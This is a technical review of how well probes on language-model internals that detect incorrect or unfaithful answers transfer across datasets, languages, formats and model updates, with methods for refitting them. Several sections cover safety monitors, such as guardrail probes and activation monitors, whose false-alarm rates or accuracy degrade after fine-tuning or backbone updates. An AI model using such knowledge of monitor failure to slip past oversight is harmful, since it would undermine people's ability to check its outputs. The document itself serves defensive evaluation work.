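Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network made up of thousands of units called neurons. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will answer a trivia question incorrectly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether the neurons that predict errors in one subject also do so in others.

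For each neuron, they multiplied its activation by the size of its outgoing weights to roughly measure how much it adds to the hidden state. They then trained a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so the classifier keeps only a few neurons. They trained one classifier per subject for each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each classifier on all six subjects. The labels mark incorrect answers. The last column of the table averages the scores of the classifiers trained on the other five subjects.

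| Subject | Form of the answer | AUROC, trained on this subject | AUROC, trained on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Free text | 0.861 | 0.536 |
| Law | One of five options | 0.796 | 0.597 |
| Finance | One of three labels | 0.811 | 0.568 |
| Science | One of four options | 0.802 | 0.590 |
| Morality | One of two labels | 0.846 | 0.574 |
| Flaws in code | One of two labels | 0.585 | 0.515 |

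The overall average drops from 0.783 to 0.563. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that errors in different subjects involve different neurons. But the task and the form of the answer also change with the subject. The finance questions ask for the sentiment of a sentence, while the trivia questions ask for a fact. Transfer is best between law and science, at 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects involve structured reasoning, but they are also the only two multiple-choice sets.

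Some classifiers scored far below chance on a new subject. On Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgments. Vaddi and Vaddi take such results as a sign that neurons linked to errors in one subject are linked to correct answers in another. A simpler possibility is that the classifier detects which answer the model chose.

An error detector's score can reverse between tasks because the model favors a different answer, even if no neuron changes its role. Suppose a model checks 100 pieces of code for flaws, and 20 have one. It says "yes" to 18 of the flawed pieces and to 40 of the sound ones. "Yes" answers then make up 40 of its 42 errors and 18 of its 58 correct answers, so a detector that flags every "yes" as an error has an AUROC of (1 + 40/42 − 18/58) / 2, or 0.82. If the same model says "no" too often on moral questions, with the "yes" and "no" counts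 swapped, the same detector scores 0.18. Comparing only answers in which the model made the same choice would show how much of the signal remains without this effect.

The selected neurons are also rather unstable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same data with a different random seed, on average both versions selected 47% of the neurons that either one selected. If each version selected 100 neurons, about 64 would be the same. Retraining alone would therefore produce some of the difference seen between subjects.

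Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, found smaller losses with a much coarser measurement. At each layer, they scored how much the direction in which the hidden state changed differed from where the model's attention went. The score is near 0 if the change points towards the tokens that received the most attention. A high score suggests that the feed-forward network, which draws on knowledge from training, contributed more. They averaged the scores over the answer's tokens to get one number per layer, and trained a small network on those numbers.

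The detector was tested on questions from SQuAD, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and HaluEval, with incorrect answers labelled. On Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC never fell below 0.66 on a new dataset. The average drop was 8.6%, compared with 10.2% for the hidden-state classifier SAPLMA, so the detector's coarser measurement transferred only slightly better. On Llama-3-8B, the lowest AUROC was 0.566.

Nearly all of the larger losses involve TriviaQA. Moving the probe among the other three datasets lowered its score by an average of 0.03 on Llama-3-8B and 0.05 on Qwen2.5-7B, but moving it from one of them to TriviaQA lowered it by 0.14 and 0.10. Zhang and colleagues used a version of TriviaQA without passages, so the model had to answer from memory. Two of the other datasets, HotpotQA and HaluEval, are closely related because HaluEval's questions were built from HotpotQA. On Llama-3-8B, a probe trained on HotpotQA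 scored 0.778 on HaluEval, slightly higher than one trained on HaluEval itself (0.760).

### New answer formats

The main evidence on how well detectors of unfaithful text handle new tasks comes from the results already described for Lookback Lens, RAGTruth's three tasks, and observer probes on HaluEval's dialogues and summaries. Scores dropped in most of those tests, often to between 0.5 and 0.7. Early studies of incorrect text found the same weakness. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* found that probes lost accuracy in new settings, and *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that error detectors did not transfer well between datasets.

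Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic comparison in *From Signals to Transfer*. They used seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. They extracted 19 kinds of features from each model and trained the same simple linear probe on each kind, so that differences in the results would come from the features. The labels again mark incorrect answers.

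When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, plain hidden states and attention features, including the lookback ratio, were hard to beat. Scores fell on a different dataset in the same format, and fell further when the format changed. The plain features lost much of their lead, and scores for some heavily compressed features fell less.

One of these, called Internal Variance, reduces the whole answer to three numbers. The first measures how much the hidden states at different layers point in different directions, the second how widely they are spread, and the third how uncertain the model was about each token. Three numbers can hold little information about topic or format, but they also hold less information about whether the text is faithful, so the probe starts from a lower score, which can't fall as far.

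Srey and colleagues replaced the linear probe with two kinds of small neural network with more capacity, and both generally did worse on new datasets. The extra capacity may have gone into learning patterns specific to the training data.

They also tried a much larger change of format. They trained probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven datasets, then had models write longer texts about 500 people, films, cities and other subjects. Gemini split these texts into claims, and the probes scored each one. Some probes still worked, especially on Qwen3-8B, where they were among the best methods on average. On Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, methods that need no training often did as well or better. For some combinations of feature and subject, performance was close to chance.

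### From English to Arabic

Researchers can change the language while keeping the questions the same. In *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026), six models answered 772 questions from TruthfulQA in English and in Arabic translation. The detector uses how much the hidden states and attention weights change from layer to layer, along with the probabilities of the generated tokens. GPT-4o labeled each answer correct or incorrect. The table gives AUROC for each training and test language.

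| Model | English → English | Arabic → English | Arabic → Arabic | English → Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.699 | 0.573 | 0.647 | 0.507 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.700 | 0.439 | 0.789 | 0.433 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.794 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.698 | 0.597 | 0.706 | 0.667 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.829 | 0.573 | 0.760 | 0.734 |

On average, the detector loses 0.13 on English and 0.12 on Arabic when it is trained on the other language, but the loss varies widely between models. The detector for Phi-4-mini loses almost nothing in either direction, while the one for SILMA-9B falls below chance in both. Transfer from English is worst for ALLaM and SILMA, the two models built with a focus on Arabic. Alansari and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data, which they think gives the two languages less of a shared representation.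 Six models are too few to test that explanation, and the detector for Aya, a multilingual model, also loses 0.26 from Arabic to English.

To move the detector between languages, Alansari and colleagues rescaled every feature separately in each language so that the English and Arabic values had the same distribution. They did this because the models give systematically lower probabilities to Arabic tokens. The rescaling needs no labels, but it does need a batch of answers in the new language. The detector might do worse without the rescaling.

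They also used HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. Detectors trained on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA averaged 0.699 there, and those trained on the English version averaged 0.650. The change of language therefore lowered the average by about 0.05, on top of any effect of the change of dataset. Individual scores on HalluScore are very imprecise, however, because the models got almost every question wrong. Phi-4-mini's reported F1 scores imply that only nine of its 206 test answers were correct. With so few, a random detector's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.10.

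### Separating the possible causes

Testing a detector on a new dataset often changes the meaning of the label, the kind of error, the length of the answer and the subject all at once. A few experiments change one of these while holding most of the others fixed.

The clearest evidence shows that a mismatch between training and test labeling rules can lower a probe's score even when the text stays the same. Srey and colleagues trained probes on the same Qwen3-8B answers with labels from three sources: word overlap with a reference answer, a model that scores agreement between texts, and Gemini's judgment of whether the answer was right. They kept the test labels fixed, and probes trained on Gemini's labels consistently did best.

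Ridder and colleagues tested what happens when the label changes from incorrect to unfaithful. They used questions about well-known subjects and supplied a passage that either agreed with or contradicted what the models had learned in training. They compared their own detector, trained on unfaithful text, with the detector from Obeso and colleagues, trained on incorrect text.

| Passage | Trained on unfaithful text | Trained on incorrect text |
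|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model's knowledge | 0.961 | 0.974 |
| Contradicts it | 0.938 | 0.851 |
| None | 0.693 | 0.723 |

The two detectors do about equally well when the passage agrees with the model's knowledge, because a faithful answer is then usually correct too. When the passage contradicts that knowledge, the detector trained on incorrect text loses 0.12 and the other loses 0.02. A difference in labels would produce this pattern, but the detectors also read different models, so the label may not explain the entire gap. Both detectors do much worse without a passage.

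Some evidence suggests that different kinds of error leave different signals. O'Neill and colleagues trained a classifier on 35 measurements of the text and of a model's internals, and ranked them by importance. Counts of phrases and names missing from the source helped detect invented details in news summaries. For the logical contradictions in ContraTales, these counts mattered much less and certain attention measurements mattered more. The false sentence in ContraTales often reuses words from the story. Lookback Lens came within 0.08 of their linear probe on the news datasets but scored only 0.48 on ContraTales, even though they had trained it on ContraTales. A detector that relies on names missing from the source would struggle with contradictions, even in stories about the same subjects as the news.

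The effects of answer length and position are harder to assess. Srey and colleagues asked models the same multiple-choice questions with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a longer one. Probes generally scored worst with the one-sentence explanation and partly recovered with the longer one. The wording around an answer can therefore weaken the signal even when the question stays the same. But this experiment does not show whether a probe trained on short answers fails on long ones because of their length. Researchers could test that by training a probe on direct answers and testing it on the same answers with a neutral sentence added before or after.

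Several results fit the idea that detectors rely on features tied to content. Compressed measurements tend to lose less than full hidden states, and simpler classifiers less than complex ones. But the CrossHallu detector still loses more than 0.1 on average, even though it uses compressed measurements and the questions are the same in both languages. Although compression removes much of the information about topic, what remains still depends on how a model processes a particular language.

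### Training on more varied data

If detectors learn the peculiarities of one dataset, training on several should help, because cues that work in only one become less useful. Two sets of experiments on incorrect answers allow a rough comparison. In the CHORD study, existing detectors trained on six benchmarks scored between 0.637 and 0.680 on a seventh, with the same language model in training and testing. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained three comparable detectors on one dataset at a time and tested them on five others. On Llama-3.1-8B, these detectors averaged between 0.528 and 0.576.

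The difference of about 0.1 favors varied training, but the benchmarks and some of the detectors differ, and six datasets may also supply more labeled answers than one. The seven-dataset probes of Srey and colleagues also don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A fair test would compare training on, say, 6,000 answers from one dataset with training on 1,000 from each of six. Volodichev and colleagues found that variety did not help when they chose attention heads on all of HaluBench.

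### Scoring a follow-up conversation

Deng and colleagues propose a different remedy, SpikeScore, which keeps an ordinary detector but measures how much its scores fluctuate over a conversation. After the model answers a question, they ask it follow-up questions until the conversation has 20 replies, counting the first answer. SAPLMA, a detector trained on one dataset, scores every reply. They expected the scores to fluctuate more when the first answer was wrong, because the model would contradict and correct itself more often.

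If sₖ is the score of reply k, SpikeScore is the largest value of

|sₖ₊₁ − 2sₖ + sₖ₋₁|

over the conversation. This is large when a score differs sharply from the ones just before and after it. Suppose the scores after a wrong answer are 0.6, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. The largest value is at the third reply, |0.4 − 1.8 + 0.5| = 0.9. If the scores after a correct answer are 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the largest value is only 0.2. The two first answers have the same score, so SAPLMA alone could not tell them apart.

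SpikeScore's formula has two properties that probably help it transfer. If a new subject raises every score by the same amount, SpikeScore does not change. It also stays the same if every score s becomes 1 − s, so a detector that ranks answers backwards on a new dataset can still produce a useful SpikeScore.

The table gives AUROC averaged over six experiments, each using a different dataset for training and the other five for testing. The datasets cover general knowledge, reading comprehension and mathematics, and their labels mark incorrect answers. InterrogateLLM and the version with perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, need no labels.

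| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA on the first answer | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.650 | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.683 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| SpikeScore with perplexity | 0.679 | 0.716 | 0.674 | 0.711 |
| SpikeScore with SAPLMA | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.787 |

SpikeScore raises SAPLMA's average by about 0.2, a large gain for a detector that keeps the same weights. SpikeScore's lead over ICR Probe is much smaller. On Llama-3.2-3B the two are nearly equal, and ICR Probe needs no extra conversation. The perplexity version also does fairly well, so part of the benefit comes from the instability of the replies and not from anything SAPLMA learned.

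Deng and colleagues also derive a lower bound of 0.775 on the chance that a wrong answer has a higher SpikeScore than a correct one, which is the AUROC. They calculated the bound from means and spreads measured on a mixture of test datasets, so it is not guaranteed to hold on a new dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model they used for those measurements, three of the six AUROC averages over separate test datasets are below 0.775.

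In a further test, they trained SAPLMA on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, and applied SpikeScore to new answers that models wrote from retrieved RAGTruth passages. SpikeScore's AUROC was between 0.763 and 0.854, compared with 0.587 to 0.634 for SAPLMA on the first answer. This is encouraging, but the result is not directly comparable with earlier scores for unfaithful text because RAGTruth's human annotations cover other models' answers.

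A useful control would give the 20 replies to a classifier that reads only text. If the model's answer visibly changes across the replies, that classifier might do just as well without the hidden states. The method also takes a lot of compute, since every answer requires 19 more replies, and it can't flag an error while the model is still writing its first answer.

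## What has to be refitted when a detector is moved

After a detector is moved, it may still rank unfaithful answers above faithful ones, but its scores may all be shifted too high or too low for the old threshold. Setting a new threshold fixes this. The detector may also stop ranking the answers correctly, which a new threshold can't fix.

AUROC helps distinguish these failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that has an AUROC of 0.85 on a new task but flags nothing may need only a new threshold. A detector with an AUROC of 0.5 needs different inputs or weights. If AUROC is far below 0.5, reversing the scores would help, but finding out that they are backwards requires labels.

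The table lists the possible repairs, roughly in order of cost.

| Repair | What the new setting must supply | Can AUROC improve? |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Answers known to be faithful, or a labeled sample | No |
| New score scale | The new base rate, or a labeled sample | No |
| New layer or other settings | A labeled sample for comparing the options | Yes |
| Map between models | Unlabeled text that both models have read | Yes |
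| New weights from few labels | Ten to a few hundred labeled examples | Yes |
| Full retraining | Usually thousands of labeled examples | Yes |

### When only the base rate changes

A detector's precision can fall sharply when unfaithful answers are less common, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Dubanowska and colleagues report that on RAGTruth, 88% of Llama-3-8B's data-to-text overviews are unfaithful, compared with 22% of its summaries. Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfaithful answers and flags 30% of faithful ones in both tasks. Among 1,000 overviews, it flags 704 of the 880 unfaithful ones and 36 of the 120 faithful ones, so its precision is 704 / 740, or 95%. Among 1,000 summaries, it flags 176 of the 220 unfaithful ones and 234 of the 780 faithful ones, so its precision is 176 / 410, or 43%.

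The detector's probabilities go wrong for the same reason. Let π be the base rate, and let U(s) and F(s) be how often unfaithful and faithful answers receive the score s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is unfaithful are

(U(s) / F(s)) × (π / (1 − π)).

If only π changes, taking logarithms gives the correction

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − ln(π_old / (1 − π_old)).

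From overviews to summaries, the log odds change by ln(0.22 / 0.78) − ln(0.88 / 0.12) = −1.27 − 1.99 = −3.26, which divides the odds by 26. A score that corresponds to a 90% chance of unfaithful text in an overview (odds of 9 to 1) corresponds to about a 26% chance in a summary (odds of 9 to 26). A score of 0.96 on the overview scale corresponds to a 50% chance in a summary.

This correction assumes that scores within each class keep the same distribution, so that U and F don't change. Under that assumption, one can also estimate the new base rate π without labels. The detector in the example flags 0.8π + 0.3(1 − π) of all answers. If it flags 41% of summaries, then π = (0.41 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.22, which is the correct base rate.

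The assumption is doubtful when the task changes. If the detector flags 50% of faithful summaries instead of 30%, it flags about 57% of all summaries, and the same calculation gives an estimated base rate of 53%. The scores alone don't show whether errors or false alarms have increased, so using a small labeled sample is much safer.

### Setting a new threshold

Rathmayr and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 while the base rate changed. On the whole RAGTruth test set, where 34.9% of answers are unfaithful, their observer probes' F1 scores were within 0.006 of those at the best threshold. But on answers from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, about 10% of which are unfaithful, the best probe's F1 fell from 0.763 to about 0.40.

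Much of that fall comes from the lower base rate, which reduces F1 even when the detector performs the same on faithful and unfaithful answers. A detector that catches 80% of unfaithful answers and flags 16% of faithful ones has an F1 of 0.76 at a base rate of 34.9% and 0.49 at a base rate of 10%. The remaining drop could come from a badly placed threshold or from weaker ranking on these two generators. The probe's probabilities also became less accurate on individual tasks. The average gap between predicted and actual rates of unfaithful text was 0.07 to 0.09 overall but reached 0.121 on one task. Rathmayr and colleagues advise setting a new threshold wherever the base rate differs from RAGTruth's, and note that the default threshold is even further off on HaluEval.

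Probes that flag harmful prompts provide the clearest case of a threshold failing while ranking accuracy barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version. Across 18 comparisons, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of them. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

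For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so 1% exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. AUROC stays the same because the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount.

Shire and Kim corrected the threshold without new labels. They ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold so that 1% of the new scores exceeded it. In their first nine comparisons, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

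The same repair should also work for an observer that reads finished answers, because a stored faithful answer is still faithful when a new observer reads it. It is harder to use with a new generator, because nobody yet knows which of its answers are faithful. The repair controls only false alarms, so measuring how many unfaithful answers the detector catches still requires labeled unfaithful answers.

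Conformal methods can guarantee a maximum false-alarm rate. Suppose someone collects 99 faithful answers from the new setting and sets the threshold at the 95th-lowest score. If the next faithful answer comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. A 1% target requires at least 99 faithful answers. Shire and Kim point out that scores from before a model update may not come from the same population as scores from after it. An old threshold therefore loses its guarantee when the model changes, even if the prompts stay the same.

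### Rescaling the scores

A threshold is enough for a yes-or-no decision. If users need the score as a probability, the usual correction fits two numbers:

corrected log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

The base-rate correction is the special case in which a is 1. Because there are only two numbers to fit, a small set of labeled answers is enough, but it must include both kinds.

Shire and Kim's results suggest that adjusting for a shift alone is often not enough. They needed both the average and the spread of the new scores to account for the changed false-positive rates, and with both they came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate in 90.5% of 63 tests. However, rescaling cannot restore a weakened signal. They cite an experiment by Varshney with constructed scores, in which a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a uniform shift but only a minority of that lost when the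 signal weakened. Studies of unfaithful text mostly report AUROC for moved detectors, so there is little direct evidence of how well rescaling works for these detectors.

### Choosing layers and settings again

ReDeEP has few fitted weights, but it requires choosing which heads and layers to use and how to weight its two measurements. Dubanowska and colleagues tested whether these choices carry over between RAGTruth and Dolly, another set of answers based on supplied text. The table gives AUROC on Llama-3-8B.

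| Tested on | Settings tuned on RAGTruth | Settings tuned on Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.754 | 0.723 |
| Dolly | 0.501 | 0.622 |

With RAGTruth's settings, ReDeEP ranks Dolly's answers no better than chance, so no choice of threshold would fix this. Its recall was 0.868 with either set of settings because the threshold was very low, so recall alone would not have revealed the failure. The smaller drop on RAGTruth is not very reassuring, since a rule that uses only the task scores about as well as ReDeEP does with Dolly's settings. The Dolly figures are also imprecise, since the reported recall and F1 would fit a test set with only 38 unfaithful answers.

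The main setting for a hidden-state probe is the layer it reads. Rathmayr and colleagues compared seven layers in the upper half of each observer, using cross-validation on 5,000 training answers. The best layers were just past the middle of the model and scored between 0.733 and 0.803, while the final layer scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower. A layer at about the same relative depth is therefore a sensible first guess for a new observer. The choice of tokens mattered even more. Reading one token near the end of the answer instead of averaging them all lowered the score by at least 0.10, even at that token's best layer.

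A layer that works well on the old data may be a bad choice for a new dataset. *DECK* (2026) describes probes trained on TriviaQA at four layers of Llama-3-8B. All four scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on held-out TriviaQA answers. On SelfAware, a different set of questions, the probes at layers 16 and 32 failed, while those at layers 8 and 24 were slightly better than chance. The TriviaQA scores did not predict this difference, so choosing a layer for a new dataset requires labels from that dataset.

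Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, avoid choosing a single layer by combining a band of neighboring layers. On three models of about 7B parameters, the band performed as well as the best single layer, without their having to identify that layer. They used matched pairs of examples from the same dataset, so the result does not show that a band transfers better than a single layer.

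### Mapping a new model without labels

The detector's old weights may work on a new model if a map converts the new model's internals into the old model's coordinates. The regression from 13B to 7B attention heads is one such map, but it was fitted for only one pair of models.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace the fitted map with a fixed set of 300 or 600 examples, called anchors. Every model reads the same anchors. The detector then describes each new example by its angle to each anchor,

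angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)),

where u and v are the hidden states of the new example and the anchor, joined across all layers. The 17th number in the detector's input is always the angle to the 17th anchor, whichever model supplies the hidden states. Rotating all of a model's hidden states leaves these angles unchanged, so the probe no longer depends on the model's coordinates.

Bakker and Louizos measure success by the share of the probe's advantage over chance that survives:

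(AUROC on the new model − 0.5) / (AUROC of a probe trained on that model − 0.5).

On average, the moved probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance, but the share varied widely. Probes that predict the correct option in two-choice MMLU questions went from 0.962 to 0.959, keeping 99% of the advantage. On two-choice TruthfulQA questions, they fell from 0.891 to 0.725, keeping only 58%. For unsafe replies to Toxic-chat prompts, AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.836. For that test, the team had first used labels from other models to pick the most reliable source probe.

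The MMLU result may be weak evidence about detecting errors. A capable model usually picks the correct option, so a probe could do well by detecting which option the model is about to choose. None of the tasks tests whether a source supports an answer. Transfer also failed in some cases where a probe trained on the new model worked well. A map can therefore remove the need for training labels, but testing the transferred probe still requires labeled examples.

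### Fine-tuned and quantized versions of the same model

Developers often fine-tune a model or quantize it (store its weights with fewer bits to save memory). The number of layers and the length of the hidden states stay the same, so an old probe still runs. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested old probes on updated versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, using probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals.

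Quantization lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter did so in 43% of tests, and training an adapter on a quantized model did so in 54%. Across all updates, the frequency of drops this large also varied with the probe's target, from 8% of tests for refusals to 57% for private information. These results don't show how often a probe for unfaithful text would drop by that much.

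*DECK* also suggests that quantization has only a mild effect. The hidden states of a 4-bit and a 16-bit Llama-3-8B had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction, and a last-layer probe gave the same result on both. A quick check is still worthwhile, because Rathmayr and colleagues saw losses from mismatched numerical precision.

Most of the signal usually remains after fine-tuning. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Realignment, which uses unlabeled text to fit a map from the updated hidden states back to the original ones, did too. It repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though the standard was lenient. According to Shire and Kim, a repair counted if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the score above 0.70.

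A realigned probe also needs a new threshold, because the old one may no longer give the intended false-positive rate. Shire and Kim fitted similar maps and found that AUROC was largely preserved. But with a map fitted by ridge regression, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests.

Longer training can weaken the signal as well as move it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a probe while reinforcement learning trains the model on coding tasks. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. A map back to the old coordinates would probably do no better, because even a new probe trained on labels could not recover the rest of the signal.

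### How far a few labels go

Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed a version of LEMON that can learn from a few labeled examples. LEMON's usual average over heads and layers discards information about individual heads. For this experiment they added a second output that keeps the heads separate, and trained both outputs together on

(1 − α) × error of the averaged output + α × error of the separate output.

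They then froze the network and fitted a logistic regression on its per-head features, using labeled examples from the new model. With α = 0.5 and ten labeled examples, this scored 0.022 higher than a logistic regression fitted on plain lookback ratios with the same labels. With more labels, the two methods scored about the same. The second output did not reduce LEMON's performance without labels as long as α was at most 0.75.

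A gain of 0.022 is small, and it disappears once there are enough labels to trust. A much simpler detector therefore seems able to get most of the benefit of labels. Ten examples are also an unreliable basis for any detector. If 10% of answers are unfaithful, a random sample of ten will include no unfaithful answers 35% of the time, and a classifier can't learn to tell the two kinds apart from such a sample.

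Srey and colleagues found that simple probes for incorrect answers became useful with about 128 to 256 labels from the same dataset, and that more labels brought modest gains. Lee and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their experiments, nearly all the signal was a difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, and removing that one direction reduced detection to chance. Estimating a difference between averages takes far fewer examples than estimating a complicated boundary.

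Those labels have to come from the setting where the detector will be used. Srey and colleagues also trained probes on 256 labeled claims from biographies and tested them on texts about films, cities and other subjects. On average, these probes did not consistently beat probes trained only on short benchmark answers. Rathmayr and colleagues found that the kind of label can matter more than the number. Probes trained on at least 100,000 answers labeled for correctness, with no source text, scored 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, while probes trained on RAGTruth's own labels scored at least 0.879. Some of that gap comes from other differences between the probes, but a gap of at least 0.08 remained when the team removed the largest of these differences.

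Unlabeled text can also help when it is used to adapt the observer model itself. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on consistent stories from ContraTales, then refitted the probe on their existing labels, and F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89. The method needs no new contradiction labels, but the stories must be known to contain no contradictions.

### A rule that is refitted for every model

*LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) describes a detector of unfaithful answers that scored between 0.925 and 0.948 on medical questions with models from five families. The paper calls it the same calibrated rule in each case, which could be mistaken for transfer.

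The detector averages the hidden states of the answer's most distinctive tokens into a list a. A separate text encoder turns the source into another list of numbers, and a linear map converts that into a list d of the same length as a. The score is the distance

D = √((a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d)),

where Σ records how the numbers usually vary together. Dividing by this usual variation makes an unusual difference count for more. The detector flags an answer when D exceeds a threshold.

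Only this formula stays the same between models. Yu and colleagues use 200 labeled examples per dataset to choose the layer and set the linear map, Σ and the threshold for each model. The map matters most. Without it, AUROC on Llama-3-8B fell from 0.942 to 0.648. The results are good evidence that the method works on many models with little labeled data, but they don't show that a detector fitted on one model works on another.

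The recipe seems to need few labels. AUROC was 0.912 when the map was fitted on 50 examples, 0.931 with 100, 0.942 with 200 and 0.943 with 1,000. But the unfaithful cases were created artificially, by making the source contradict the answer. In a harder test on HotpotQA, the detector separated faithful answers from contradicted ones with an AUROC of about 0.99, but from partly supported ones with only 0.82 to 0.86. Detecting natural errors may well require more labels.

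Yu and colleagues also moved Σ and the threshold between medical questions and HotpotQA and reported an AUROC loss of 0.026 in each direction, but that figure compares scores on two different test sets. On the same test set, AUROC falls by 0.012 for HotpotQA (from 0.928 to 0.916) and by 0.040 for the medical questions (from 0.942 to 0.902). AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so we cannot tell from these losses whether the old threshold still worked.

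### When to retrain

Fully retraining a detector, like replacing an observer, takes little computing time if labeled answers already exist. Most of the effort goes into labeling answers for a new task or domain, where the old labels may no longer represent the errors that matter.

If a retrained detector scores 0.85 where the moved one scores 0.55, the features contain the signal, and a map or a few hundred labels may recover much of it. If the retrained detector also scores about 0.55 despite plenty of labels, these features are a poor basis for a detector in that setting, and a fixed observer or a text classifier is a better option.

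### Testing a moved detector before use

1. Collect new answers from each task and label them against the supplied text alone. With 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful answers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. If one answer in ten is unfaithful, finding 100 means labeling about 1,000.
2. Use half of the labeled answers for adjustments and keep the other half for the final test. Put all answers to the same source in the same half.
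3. Run the detector unchanged and calculate AUROC separately for each task. Compare it with a rule based on answer length and with a text classifier.
4. If the ranking is good enough, set a new threshold on the adjustment half. If it isn't, try the repairs that can improve AUROC, starting with the cheapest, and then set the threshold.
5. On the final test half, measure recall, the false-positive rate and precision at the new threshold. If this half contains more unfaithful answers than users will see, recalculate precision with the real base rate.
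6. Store some of the faithful answers. After every update to the model that the detector reads, score them again, and repeat the full test if the share flagged has changed noticeably.
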